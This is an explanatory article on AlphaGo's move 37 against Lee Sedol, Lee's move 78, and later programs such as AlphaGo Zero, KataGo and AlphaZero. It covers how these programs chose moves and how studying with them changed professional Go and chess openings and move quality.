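# Move 37 and other AI-found strategies in Go and chess: what professionals and researchers made of them

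## What was move 37, and was it as good as people said?

Move 37 is a move in the board game Go that the computer program AlphaGo played on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. It was the 37th move of the game, counting both players' stones. Professionals watching the game had not expected it, and some thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, won the game and then the match. The move is now the best-known example of a strategy that a machine found and human experts had missed. Programs later found other such strategies in Go, and DeepMind's later program AlphaZero found some in chess. Professionals of both games now study with programs of this kind. Researchers have also found odd strategies that reliably beat Go programs far stronger than any human, and they disagree about what these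 defeats show.

### The rules, and the value of the edge

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross, and Black goes first. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. Stones never move, but a player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points can never be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot escape capture dead.

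The player who controls more of the board wins. Under Chinese rules, which governed Lee's match, players get one point for each of their stones left on the board and one for each empty intersection those stones surround, which is called territory. White gets 7.5 extra points for moving second.

Territory takes the fewest stones to enclose near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Players count lines from the edge inwards. A stone on the third line makes fairly secure territory between it and the edge, while one on the fourth line secures less but has more influence on the centre. The outer three lines hold 192 of the board's 361 points, so a player who gives the opponent everything below the fourth line gives away a lot.

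Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone on the side nearer the centre, to press it down towards the edge. Players normally use it against a third-line stone, and the opponent gets two lines of territory in return for being held low. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line against a fourth-line stone, which offered Lee three lines of territory. Professionals had long thought that was too much to give up.

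### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) described AlphaGo about six weeks before the match. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess. No computer can search all the continuations, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to choose a small part of them to examine.

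The policy network proposes moves by giving each a probability. The DeepMind team trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server to predict the human player's move, and it was right 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself and shifting towards the moves that won. The team took another 30 million positions from the improved copy's games and trained the value network to estimate from the position alone who would win. They took each position from a different game because a value network trained on whole human games had memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions.

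The tree search puts the networks to work. It builds up a tree of possible continuations, one simulated line at a time. At each position *s* along a line, the program follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through this move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). P is the policy network's probability for the move. N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. So u is a bonus for moves that look promising but have hardly been tried, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often. When a line reaches a new position at the end of the tree, AlphaGo scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast, crude game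 played from there to the finish. It then uses the score to update the average for every move along the line. At the end of its thinking time, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The probabilities P came from the network that imitated humans. The self-play copy beat that network in more than 80% of their games, but Silver and colleagues found that the whole program played better with the imitating network, presumably because people consider a wider spread of good moves. The version in Seoul was stronger than the one in the paper but had the same basic design. On the broadcast of game two, Thore Graepel of DeepMind described a policy network that imitated strong players, a value network and a search.

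An example with invented numbers shows how such a search can choose a move that the policy network rates at 1 in 10,000. Suppose there are only two moves, an ordinary one with P = 0.9999 and a strange one with P = 0.0001, and c is 1. The ordinary move leads to an even game, so its Q stays at 0. The strange move's Q also starts at 0 because the search hasn't tried it yet. At first the ordinary move has a much larger bonus and gets every visit. Its bonus falls as its visits increase, while the strange move's bonus rises with the total number of visits. After about 10,000 simulations both bonuses are 0.01, and the search tries the strange move for the first time. If the resulting position scores +0.04, a 52% chance of winning, the strange move's total is 0.045 against 0.01, so the search visits it again. If deeper lines confirm the +0.04, the strange move has more visits than the ordinary one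 after about 20,000 simulations, and AlphaGo plays it. If the first visit had scored −0.04 instead, the search would not have tried the move again for more than half a million simulations.

The policy network determines how soon the search considers a move, and the evaluations determine what happens afterwards. The most quoted number about move 37 comes from the policy network. David Silver, the paper's first author, looked inside the program after the game and found that it put the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave the figure correctly on Google's blog a few days later, as the chance of the move "being played by a human". The program's winning chances came from its evaluations and its search, though people often repeat the figure as AlphaGo's chance of winning or as the odds that the move would work. Google DeepMind's page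 *AlphaGo* gives the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" without saying by whom. The training games came mostly from strong amateurs playing online, so the figure measures how foreign the move was to their habits. The professional commentators added that none of their colleagues would have played it either.

### Game two, 10 March 2016

Near the end of the game's first hour, Lee, playing White, put a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who played AlphaGo's moves on the board, then placed a black stone diagonally next to it.

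Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, and Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*, hosted the English-language broadcast. Two remarks about the move, "That's a very surprising move" and "I thought it was a mistake," are often attributed to one man or the other as a single quotation. In Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*, they appear one after the other without speakers' names. They read like an exchange, probably Redmond and then Garlock, so it is not certain who said "mistake". But the computer scientist Ken Regan, who was watching live, wrote in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay from the days between games two and three, that Redmond first took the move for a transmission error and pointed to a spot three lines further down as the "more normal move". Regan's own first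 thought was that a beginner might play like this.

Lee almost certainly did not leave the room because of move 37, though some accounts say he did. Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) passed on a *Korea Herald* report that the move "made human champion Lee leave his seat", and RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo Beat a Go World Champion* says he got up and walked out after seeing it. But in the film Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and who served as a judge in Seoul, says that Lee had gone out to smoke and that AlphaGo played on. One of the people watching then looks forward to seeing Lee's face when he comes back. Reporters who saw an empty chair and a shocking move seem to have got the order of events wrong.

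Accounts differ on how long Lee then thought. Fan says in the film that such a reply normally takes a minute or two and that this one took more than 12. Regan says Lee used over 15 of the 95 minutes left on the clock, and press reports at the time said nearly 15. Some of the difference may come from whether they count the minutes Lee spent outside while the clock was running.

Fan's opinion of the move changed during the game. In Coconote's transcript, Fan recalls first thinking that humans never play there "because it's bad". Later Fan saw that the stone connected the black stones already on the board, like a network. Cade Metz's report from Seoul, excerpted by cur.at, quotes Fan at the end of this change: "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move." Fan kept repeating the word "beautiful". Redmond said after the game that there had been "a great beauty to the opening",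 referring to the opening as a whole.

Lee did not single out the move that evening. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports that he was "quite speechless" at the press conference, said he had never felt ahead, and called AlphaGo's game near-perfect. His famous verdict, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," comes from the film, where he says he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities until this move changed his mind.

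### Did the move win the game?

Google DeepMind calls move 37 "pivotal" and credits it with helping to win the game. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, reported that Fan Hui and two Chinese 9-dan professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, had written commentaries for DeepMind on all five games, which included the assessments AlphaGo made during play. Fan's praise in the article is for "creative new strategies" in general, and he warns that no one strategy can guarantee success.

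AlphaGo's reported confidence during game two does not suggest that move 37 was the turning point. According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of victory from about the midpoint of the game, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The game lasted 211 moves, so the midpoint came about 70 moves after move 37. If move 37 had decided the game, the program's estimate of its chances should have shown it sooner.

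Human experts also attributed Lee's loss to something other than move 37. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan commentator, thought Lee had played safe and then lost through mistakes in overtime, when he had 60 seconds for each move. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches after move 37. Regan concludes that the move "did not win the game" but was a blow in human terms, and draws a comparison with Garry Kasparov's below-par play against the chess computer Deep Blue. That may well be right, but it would be hard to prove from one game.

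Analysis by stronger programs has since given firmer evidence that move 37 was good. KataGo is a free Go program, trained by self-play, that plays well above human level. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. But Black had alternatives about as good, and Lee's reply was sound. KataGo's estimate of who is winning barely changes over move 37 and the moves around it.

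KataGo also makes the move less mysterious. A recent version of its policy network gives the move about a quarter of the total probability before any search, whereas AlphaGo's model of human play gave it one ten-thousandth. The sequences that follow the move are fairly plain, with no deep trick that only a vast calculation could find. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having fifty or a hundred moves later, and human players in 2016 undervalued such shapes. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an account by Go teachers, explains, much as Fan did, that the stone linked distant parts of the board, helped several weak black groups at once and prepared later attacks. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the result and cannot show that the shoulder hit was better than a quieter move.

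### Lee's answer in game four

Three days later, with the match already lost at 3–0, Lee played the other famous move of the series, move 78. AlphaGo, again Black, had built a large area in the upper part of the board and led by roughly ten points, by Go Magic's estimate. Move 78 was a wedge, a stone played between two enemy stones, in a place that looked sealed. Hassabis put the chance of it being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37.

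AlphaGo answered badly, and its play then deteriorated. Google's running report on the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), puts the mistake at move 79. Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87" (reproduced in techyes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, 2016). Both statements can be right if the program's evaluation stayed high for several moves after the actual error. Its estimated chance of winning then dropped steeply, and it began to play moves that lost points and gained nothing. AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so once every line looked lost it had little reason to prefer a sensible move to a silly one. It resigned after move 180.

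The search rule may explain why Lee's wedge, move 78, was so effective. AlphaGo used the same kind of probabilities to predict its opponent's moves as to propose its own, and the search takes a long time to first try a reply with a tiny P. Move 78 would therefore have been slow to surface, as move 37 was. This is an inference from the published design, and errors in the value network must also have contributed. The DeepMind team knew before the match that AlphaGo misjudged some positions. In the film, one of them describes it as sometimes "completely delusional" about whether a group is alive or dead, and the team did not expect to fix this in time.

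Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant", and word went round the press conference that Gu Li had called it divine, but doubts about whether it worked began the same day. A post in apetresc's forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) noted that Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee, professionals commentating for the American Go Association, could not make it work if Black answered correctly. Others had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, then the leading Chinese player, had found lines that favoured Lee. Go Magic reports that, according to later programs, the move should fail and Black was still comfortably ahead after it, so Lee needed AlphaGo to make a mistake, which it did.

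So the machine's celebrated move was sound and did not decide its game, while the human's celebrated move was unsound and did.

### Three things "creative" can mean

People who called these moves creative were praising different things. One was how unlikely a human was to play them, which was 1 in 10,000 for both move 37 and move 78. But improbable moves are easy to find, since most of the 250 or so legal moves in a position are improbable because they are terrible.

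Another claim is that the move is strong. This is true of move 37, though it was one of several good choices. Move 78 fails against best play, but it was an excellent practical try for Lee, who was losing and had little time left, and none of the quiet alternatives would have won him the game. When Lee and Fan spoke of creativity and beauty, they meant a move that no one would think of and that turned out to be good.

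The last is that other players can learn from it. A surprising and correct move may still hold no general lesson if it works only because of the details of one position. Move 78 was largely of that sort, and showed more about AlphaGo's weaknesses than about Go. Move 37 called into question a general rule about how much a fifth-line shoulder hit gives up, and some professionals saw this at once. Song Taegon, a Korean 9-dan commentator, said after game four that people had started to rethink moves they used to regard as bad. Kim Seongryong, also a Korean 9-dan commentator, felt that a week of watching had already improved his own play. Those are impressions from the week of the match, and only the games that professionals played in the following years can show whether they learned from the move.

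By 2025 and 2026, AI researchers were using "move 37" outside Go to mean an effective idea from an AI system that no human would have considered. The term often also implied that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error towards a goal, as in self-play) can reach ideas that imitating people cannot. The original move partly supports that claim. Imitation alone would almost never have chosen it, and the value network that AlphaGo learned from self-play helped rank it above the moves that human players preferred. But the term tends to suggest something more exceptional than the original move, which was one good move among others.

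## How did AI-found strategies change professional play?

Professionals learned more from AlphaGo's successors than from the five games in Seoul. In the last days of 2016, an unknown player, called Master on one Go server and Magister on another, began beating professionals. Bambusch (2017), in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, counted 41 straight wins by the end of the year and 60 by 4 January. The losers included Park Junghwan, Korea's top player, and Ke Jie, by then ranked first in the world. The unknown player was a new version of AlphaGo, now usually called AlphaGo Master. The games were fast, which hurts people more than programs, but the short time limits don't explain a score as lopsided as 60–0.

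Infoproc's *AlphaGo BetaGo Returns* (2017) reproduces a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Ke, then 19, wrote on social media after losing. He said computers had shown that humans were "completely wrong" after thousands of years of improving their tactics, and that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." In May 2017 he played AlphaGo again in Wuzhen, China, with hours to think, and lost all three games.

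Unlike Master, which had learned partly from human games, AlphaGo Zero, announced by DeepMind that October, learned without them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network that played at random and gave it only the rules. A tree search used the network's guesses to find better moves. They then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and repeated the cycle. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

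Zero's training suggests that human theory was incomplete and in places mistaken, but that Ke's "completely wrong" goes too far. Without ever seeing a human game, Zero found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that human players believe give both sides a fair result. A single appearance among millions of games wouldn't mean much, but after 47 hours of training, the corner sequence Zero played most often was one that human professionals also played often. It later switched to a variation that nobody had known.

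The moves AlphaGo Zero didn't play are harder to interpret. 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* describes a traditional human answer to a double attack on a corner stone that never appears in AlphaGo's published games. The program may have tried it and rejected it, or hardly looked at it, and a professional can't tell which from the games alone.

### The early invasion at the 3-3 point

A common opening move is a stone on the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both edges, which builds influence toward the centre but leaves the corner open. An opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, diagonally between that stone and the corner, and usually survive there. Players knew this long before AlphaGo, but teachers condemned invading early.

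Resigning in Sente (2021), a Go strategy blog, explains why players frowned on invading at the 3-3 point early in the game when the opponent held the 4-4 point. In the textbook sequence, White invades, Black blocks on one side, White pushes along the other, and Black bends round in front. White then secures the corner with moves on the second line, and Black answers each with a stone on the outside. White gets the corner and the next move elsewhere, but Black's stones seal White in and leave few weaknesses to attack. At that stage the board is nearly empty, so Black's wall can help in every direction. Later, when other stones limit the wall's reach, the same invasion may be worthwhile. According to the Asia Business Daily, Korean players also thought an early 3-3 move was petty because it clung to territory when there was a whole board to play for.

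AlphaGo improved the textbook corner invasion by leaving out some of the second-line exchanges, as DeepMind explained in an April 2017 post. This leaves the invader's corner slightly unsettled, but the invader can either break out or finish the textbook sequence later, and the opponent cannot prevent both. Each omitted exchange would have added a stone to the opponent's wall, so the invader takes the corner and gives up only moderate influence.

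AlphaGo also valued walls in general less than most players did. The current version of the same post (DeepMind, 2017) covers another corner sequence, the "new Magic Sword", in which White lets Black build an imposing wall in exchange for territory. Most players would have rejected this for White. AlphaGo evaluated the wall as worth less than it looks, and even as a target if Black doesn't use a move to reinforce it. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top professionals, tried the line in a tournament and won. Strong players can check the case for omitting an exchange by reading out what happens without it, but the value of a wall depends on the rest of the game, so professionals had to rely much more on the program's evaluation of walls.

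Master had rarely used the early invasion, although The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) says that it played at the 3-3 point regularly. In the American Go E-Journal, Michael Redmond counted two early invasions in Master's 60 online games. The move became common in the 50 games AlphaGo played against itself, which DeepMind began to publish after the Wuzhen match. Redmond found about 40 early invasions in those games.

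Ke had already taken up the idea. *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes him playing on a 3-3 point in the first game at Wuzhen with just three stones on the board. The World of Chinese reports a gasp from the commentary room when a 3-3 point was played on move seven. These were probably different moves, the first into an empty corner and the second an invasion.

A columnist in the American Go E-Journal soon saw early invasions throughout professional tournaments, including several by Ke, some as early as Black's second stone. The columnist wrote that a year before, a strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for this, and a teacher would have screamed. The first imitations were not always accurate. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* analyses a game in which Ke and Li Qincheng both missed the right moment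 for a routine exchange because they had little experience with the shape. Some people were already arguing that the 3-3 invasion should be the first choice against a 4-4 stone, but the article concluded only that it had become one more option.

### The flying knife and the Chinese opening

The shortened invasion was simple, but it led to some of the most complicated joseki in the game. In December 2017 Uberdude, a strong British amateur, noted in *Development of new big fighting joseki after 3-3 invasion* that professionals were fighting on in positions AlphaGo had usually left alone. The best known of the resulting long sequences is the "flying knife", some of whose variations run to about 50 moves and fill a large part of the board. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, says that professionals still fall into traps in it after years of study. Players in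 the forum thread *3-3 invasion joseki used to be so simple* recommend simpler variations for anyone who would rather avoid the flying knife than learn it.

In the Chinese opening, a professional standard for decades, Black places stones in two neighbouring corners and a third along the side between them, to outline a large area that is awkward for the opponent to enter. Resigning in Sente (2021) says that openings of this kind largely disappeared from top play after AlphaGo. One likely reason is the 3-3 invasion. One of Black's corner stones is normally on a 4-4 point, and an opponent who can take the corner beneath it at little loss has less to fear from Black's framework outside it.

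### Studying with KataGo

DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the Wuzhen match and never released it, so professionals turned to programs they could run themselves. Leela became available in February 2017, and Leela Zero and KataGo followed. Korean professionals now use KataGo most. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026), a repost of Michelle Kim's article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, works with it. Shin opens KataGo every morning, looks at the blue spot that marks its recommended move, and rearranges the stones to find out why it recommends that move. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours doing this.

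KataGo shows each move's estimated chance of winning and the expected margin in points, but it doesn't give reasons, so players work them out by experimenting. Morse guesses first. He might expect a different move to gain half a point, find that KataGo rates it three points worse, and then look for the cause. He says players who look at the program's answer first learn less because they have no guess left to test. Answering such questions used to require the help of strong human players, which for an American usually meant moving to Asia.

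The change could be painful for established professionals. Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, told Michelle Kim that she needed time "to abandon everything I had learned before". She now gets a feeling for good moves from KataGo, more than arguments for them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in South Korea, says that even top players have not worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves.

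Nam also thinks the programs have especially helped women, because the best training used to take place in circles of male players that were hard for women to enter. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Her success alone doesn't prove Nam's explanation, though women do now have better access to strong training. Kim Chae-young says she also benefited from checking top men's games with AI, which showed her how often they made mistakes.

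The new way of studying has drawbacks too. A player commenting on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that people now review games with an engine instead of with each other. Discussion was much of the reason to review games together, and an engine can't take part in it.

### Uniform openings or freedom from dogma

Many players complain that everyone now opens the same way, and game records support them. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They calculated how often professionals used each pattern, defined as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought. Before Leela's release, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total in any year. Afterwards their share rose to 37%. The most popular new pattern had almost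 never appeared before 2017 and soon reached 18.7%.

The researchers also calculated the chance that two patterns drawn at random from the same year are identical. It rose from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. The strongest players converged most. In 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Players also spent less time on these opening moves and more on later ones, as one would expect if they had prepared the opening at home.

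The study has no comparison group of professionals without AI, but the concentration had been stable for more than a decade before it jumped, and it's hard to think of another cause. According to Michelle Kim, a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that Shin's moves matched AI's choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. That statistic needs more caution, because a strong player finds many of the best moves without help, so not all of the matches are copying.

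Ke told a Chinese news outlet in 2021 that watching the same openings over and over was "very tiring and painful". Lee went further, telling Michelle Kim that he had learned Go as an art and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art."

Other professionals welcomed the programs because they made more moves acceptable. After playing with AlphaGo as a partner in Wuzhen, Gu Li said in the American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2017) that such games would "give us new ideas about how to play". Morse argues that the lasting lesson is flexibility. In his view, a player can leave almost any corner sequence halfway if a move elsewhere is more valuable, so general principles now matter more than exact move orders. He says that before AI, professionals had to memorise sequences such as the Large Avalanche, an old joseki with many branches. Morse took up Go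 only after the match between Lee and AlphaGo, so he knows the earlier period mostly at second hand.

These two verdicts conflict less than they seem. The old rule against early 3-3 invasions had kept players from making a good move, so dropping it gave them more options. But the programs also rank the options, and most professionals choose from those ranked highest. Choi and colleagues' measure may also miss some of the flexibility that Morse describes, because they discarded sequences in which one player moved twice in a row in the same corner, which can happen when the other plays elsewhere. Their records stop in 2021, so they can't show whether openings have become more varied since.

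Lee's explanation for his retirement has changed somewhat. When he retired in November 2019, aged 36, he told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one "there is an entity that cannot be defeated", as the American Go E-Journal reported. In August 2026 he told Yeon (2026), in the Korean newspaper interview *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람*, that he had wanted to advance the game's technique and inspire people by showing them a way forward, and that this lost its meaning once players had to follow AI. The later explanation seems more revealing, since plenty of people enjoy competing for second place.

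In September 2026 he was more hopeful about the players who had stayed. Jang (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports him saying at a conference in Seoul that professionals who have studied AI for years understand it much better and have begun to play a human game again. He thinks a player who understands even three of every ten moves that a program suggests can be among the best. He added that Shin is now so much stronger than him that he would need handicap stones, extra stones placed before the game starts, to have a competitive game. Morse similarly has the impression that top players no longer use most of what they learn against AI in their games with one another. No one has yet tested this impression on game records, as Choi and colleagues tested the earlier convergence.

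### AlphaZero in chess

Chess professionals had been preparing with superhuman programs for years when DeepMind presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and games against itself, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. During a game, its network guided a search of about 80,000 positions a second. Stockfish, the leading free engine, searched about 70 million a second and evaluated them using rules that people had written and tuned.

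In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish's supporters objected to the conditions. Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, pointed out that the Stockfish version used was a year old and had too little memory for its many processors, and that a fixed minute per move kept it from using its skill at managing time. AlphaZero also ran on Google's specialised chips, so nobody could say what equal hardware would mean. DeepMind answered many of these complaints in a paper in *Science* in December 2018. With more memory for Stockfish and normal tournament time limits, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of prepared openings. But DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not repeat the match.

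Grandmasters cared more about how AlphaZero won. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that it found interesting new strategies even though people had already analysed chess heavily with engines. The fullest account is *Game Changer* (2019), by the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who had DeepMind's cooperation and access to unpublished games. One of their themes is that AlphaZero often pushed its rook's pawn, the pawn at the edge of the board, up to the enemy king's shelter, where it took away escape squares and remained a threat for the rest of the game. Another is that AlphaZero would sacrifice a pawn or more with no immediate way to win it back, because its pieces would stay better placed for dozens of moves.

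Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero was one of the heroes who had recently influenced him, and that he had become a very different player in style. He had an outstanding year, and commentators saw AlphaZero's influence in his rook's-pawn advances and his willingness to give up pawns.

It's hard to say how much of the change in chess came from AlphaZero. Grandmasters could study the games that DeepMind published, but they couldn't run the program on positions of their own. Instead they used Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that volunteers began building in 2018 using AlphaZero's published method, and which often chose similar moves. Stockfish added a neural network in 2020, so both of the main tools for opening preparation were then partly learned. The ideas weren't entirely new, either. The Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen liked to push rook's pawns in the 1960s,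 and Tigran Petrosian, world champion in that decade, was famous for giving up a rook for a bishop or knight to gain a lasting positional advantage. A player who advanced a rook's pawn in 2021 might have been influenced by AlphaZero, Leela, the new Stockfish or Larsen, and may not know which.

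## Do professionals make better moves since AI, and why?

Professional Go players make better opening moves than they did before 2016, at least as measured by programs far stronger than they are. Two research teams, using different programs and different collections of games, both found an improvement that began soon after AlphaGo's victory. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from memorised openings.

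### Seventy-one years of openings

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They took only the first 60 moves of each game, because players seem to learn most from AI in the opening. For each move, KataGo chose its own best move in the same position. It then estimated the player's chance of winning after its own choice and after the move the player actually made. The decision quality of the human move, in percentage points, is

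100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human move).

Suppose KataGo estimates Black's chance of winning at 52% after the move it would choose and 49% after the move Black played. Black's move lowered that chance by 3 percentage points, so its decision quality is 97. A player who finds KataGo's move scores 100.

The researchers estimated how decision quality changed from year to year, adjusting for differences between players so that changes in who was playing would not distort the trend. They were surprised to find that quality stayed nearly flat from 1950 to 2016. Decades of study groups and published theory had barely improved professionals' opening moves, as measured by KataGo. Quality rose steeply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

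Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. Nearly every game departs from all earlier games in the collection, and they call the move where this happens the novel move. They subtract its move number from 60, so a novel move at move 10 scores 50 and one at move 7 scores 53. The score drifted downwards over time, as expected, because a growing record makes it harder to do something new early on. It then jumped when the programs arrived.

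This finding can be true even though *The dual edges of AI* found that corner openings became much more uniform in the same years. That study counted eight-move patterns in a single corner, while the novelty score depends on the order of moves over the whole board. Players who use few corner patterns can still combine them in orders that nobody has used.

New moves also got better. Before AI, a game's novel move scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the move number. After AI, the other moves improved by 0.60 points and the novel ones by 1.11, which cut the difference to 0.09. The other moves are not all familiar, though, because they include everything played after the novel move, when the sequence was also new. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI freed players to try new moves and that this improved their play, but they leave open whether the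 novelty caused the improvement.

### The first 30 moves, before and after February 2017

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, looked more closely at the years around the change. They used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. They divided the games at February 2017, when an update made Leela the first publicly available program to surpass the best professionals.

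Before that date, a professional's move left the player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower, on average, than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 30%. The improvement grew from quarter to quarter, as one would expect if players were gradually learning. Errors, meaning moves that lowered the chance of winning by 10 points or more, fell by 33.7%. Such errors are rare so early in the game, and over the whole period a player made about one every eight games. The size of a player's worst mistake fell by 21.9%.

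Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, depending on the statistical model. Weaker professionals also improved slightly more than stronger ones, with gains of up to 49.3% in the bottom two tenths and up to 44.8% in the top tenth. Chinese and Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to the programs.

The younger players' extra gain was largest in the first 30 moves, where it averaged 0.203 points per move, compared with 0.050 over moves 1 to 180. If those two averages are comparable, the extra gain after move 30 was about 0.02 points per move. Choi and colleagues attribute this to players having had the most to learn in the opening, where they had relied on convention because it offers the most choices and is the hardest part to calculate. But the same pattern would appear if players had mainly memorised openings.

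The strength of the program seems to matter. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals. Early chess computers had a more limited effect than the Go programs. In a study that Choi and colleagues discuss, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) compared Western European players, who could get chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who could not get them until 1989. The computers helped players who were weaker than the machines, probably by replacing scarce human training partners.

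### Better judgement or better memory?

Both studies graded moves with a program that professionals also studied with. A player who memorises the opening KataGo rates highest gets a perfect score from KataGo without understanding it. Copying a move that the program overrates also raises a player's score without improving their play. Overrating probably explains only a small part of the measured improvement, because these programs beat all human players with the moves they recommend, but memorised openings could explain a large part.

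Players have been copying AI. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, describe an analysis of 300 years of games in which human moves agreed more and more often with those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, with a steep increase from 2017. Choi and colleagues found that the younger players' extra gain in agreement was largest for the program's first choice, at 3.1 percentage points, and smaller for its top five, at 1.8. They take this as evidence that players learned from AI, and it is, but it doesn't show whether the players learned principles or memorized moves.

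Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation theory in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game in the record, so a player can't have memorised the whole position. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line also improved.

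These results make it unlikely that memory explains everything, but it could still explain part of each one. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may be its second, or the first choice of the program the player studied with. A game that is new as a whole can still contain a long memorised corner sequence such as the flying knife. Professionals also prepare for the ways an opponent is likely to leave the main line.

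To test whether professionals had copied their new moves from AI, Shin and colleagues generated 600,000 moves of AI play and added them to the record as if they had come before 2016. If professionals had merely repeated the programs' discoveries, many of their novel moves would no longer have counted as new. The novelty trend hardly changed, which is good evidence against wholesale copying of complete openings. But at 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves are only 10,000 games, and players had access to far more, from several programs. The test also compares whole-board sequences, so it would not detect an idea that a player copied into a different game.

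It isn't possible to tell from the timing which part of the AI boom mattered. AlphaGo Master's online games and AlphaGo's games against itself also came out within a few months of the Leela update, and players could have learned from them without running a program. A cause unrelated to AI is less likely, because it would have had to start abruptly at the same time, after 66 years in which move quality barely changed.

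Neither study has a group of professionals unaffected by AI. Choi and colleagues compare younger players with older ones, but acknowledge that the older players used the programs too, which probably makes their estimate of the difference too small. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) has something closer to a control group, because it compares players who had access to AI programs with players who did not. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, the players without access were serving in the South Korean army, and they did not improve significantly while their peers did. This is the best evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. However, the soldiers probably had less time for Go of any kind, and a small group can improve without the change being statistically significant.

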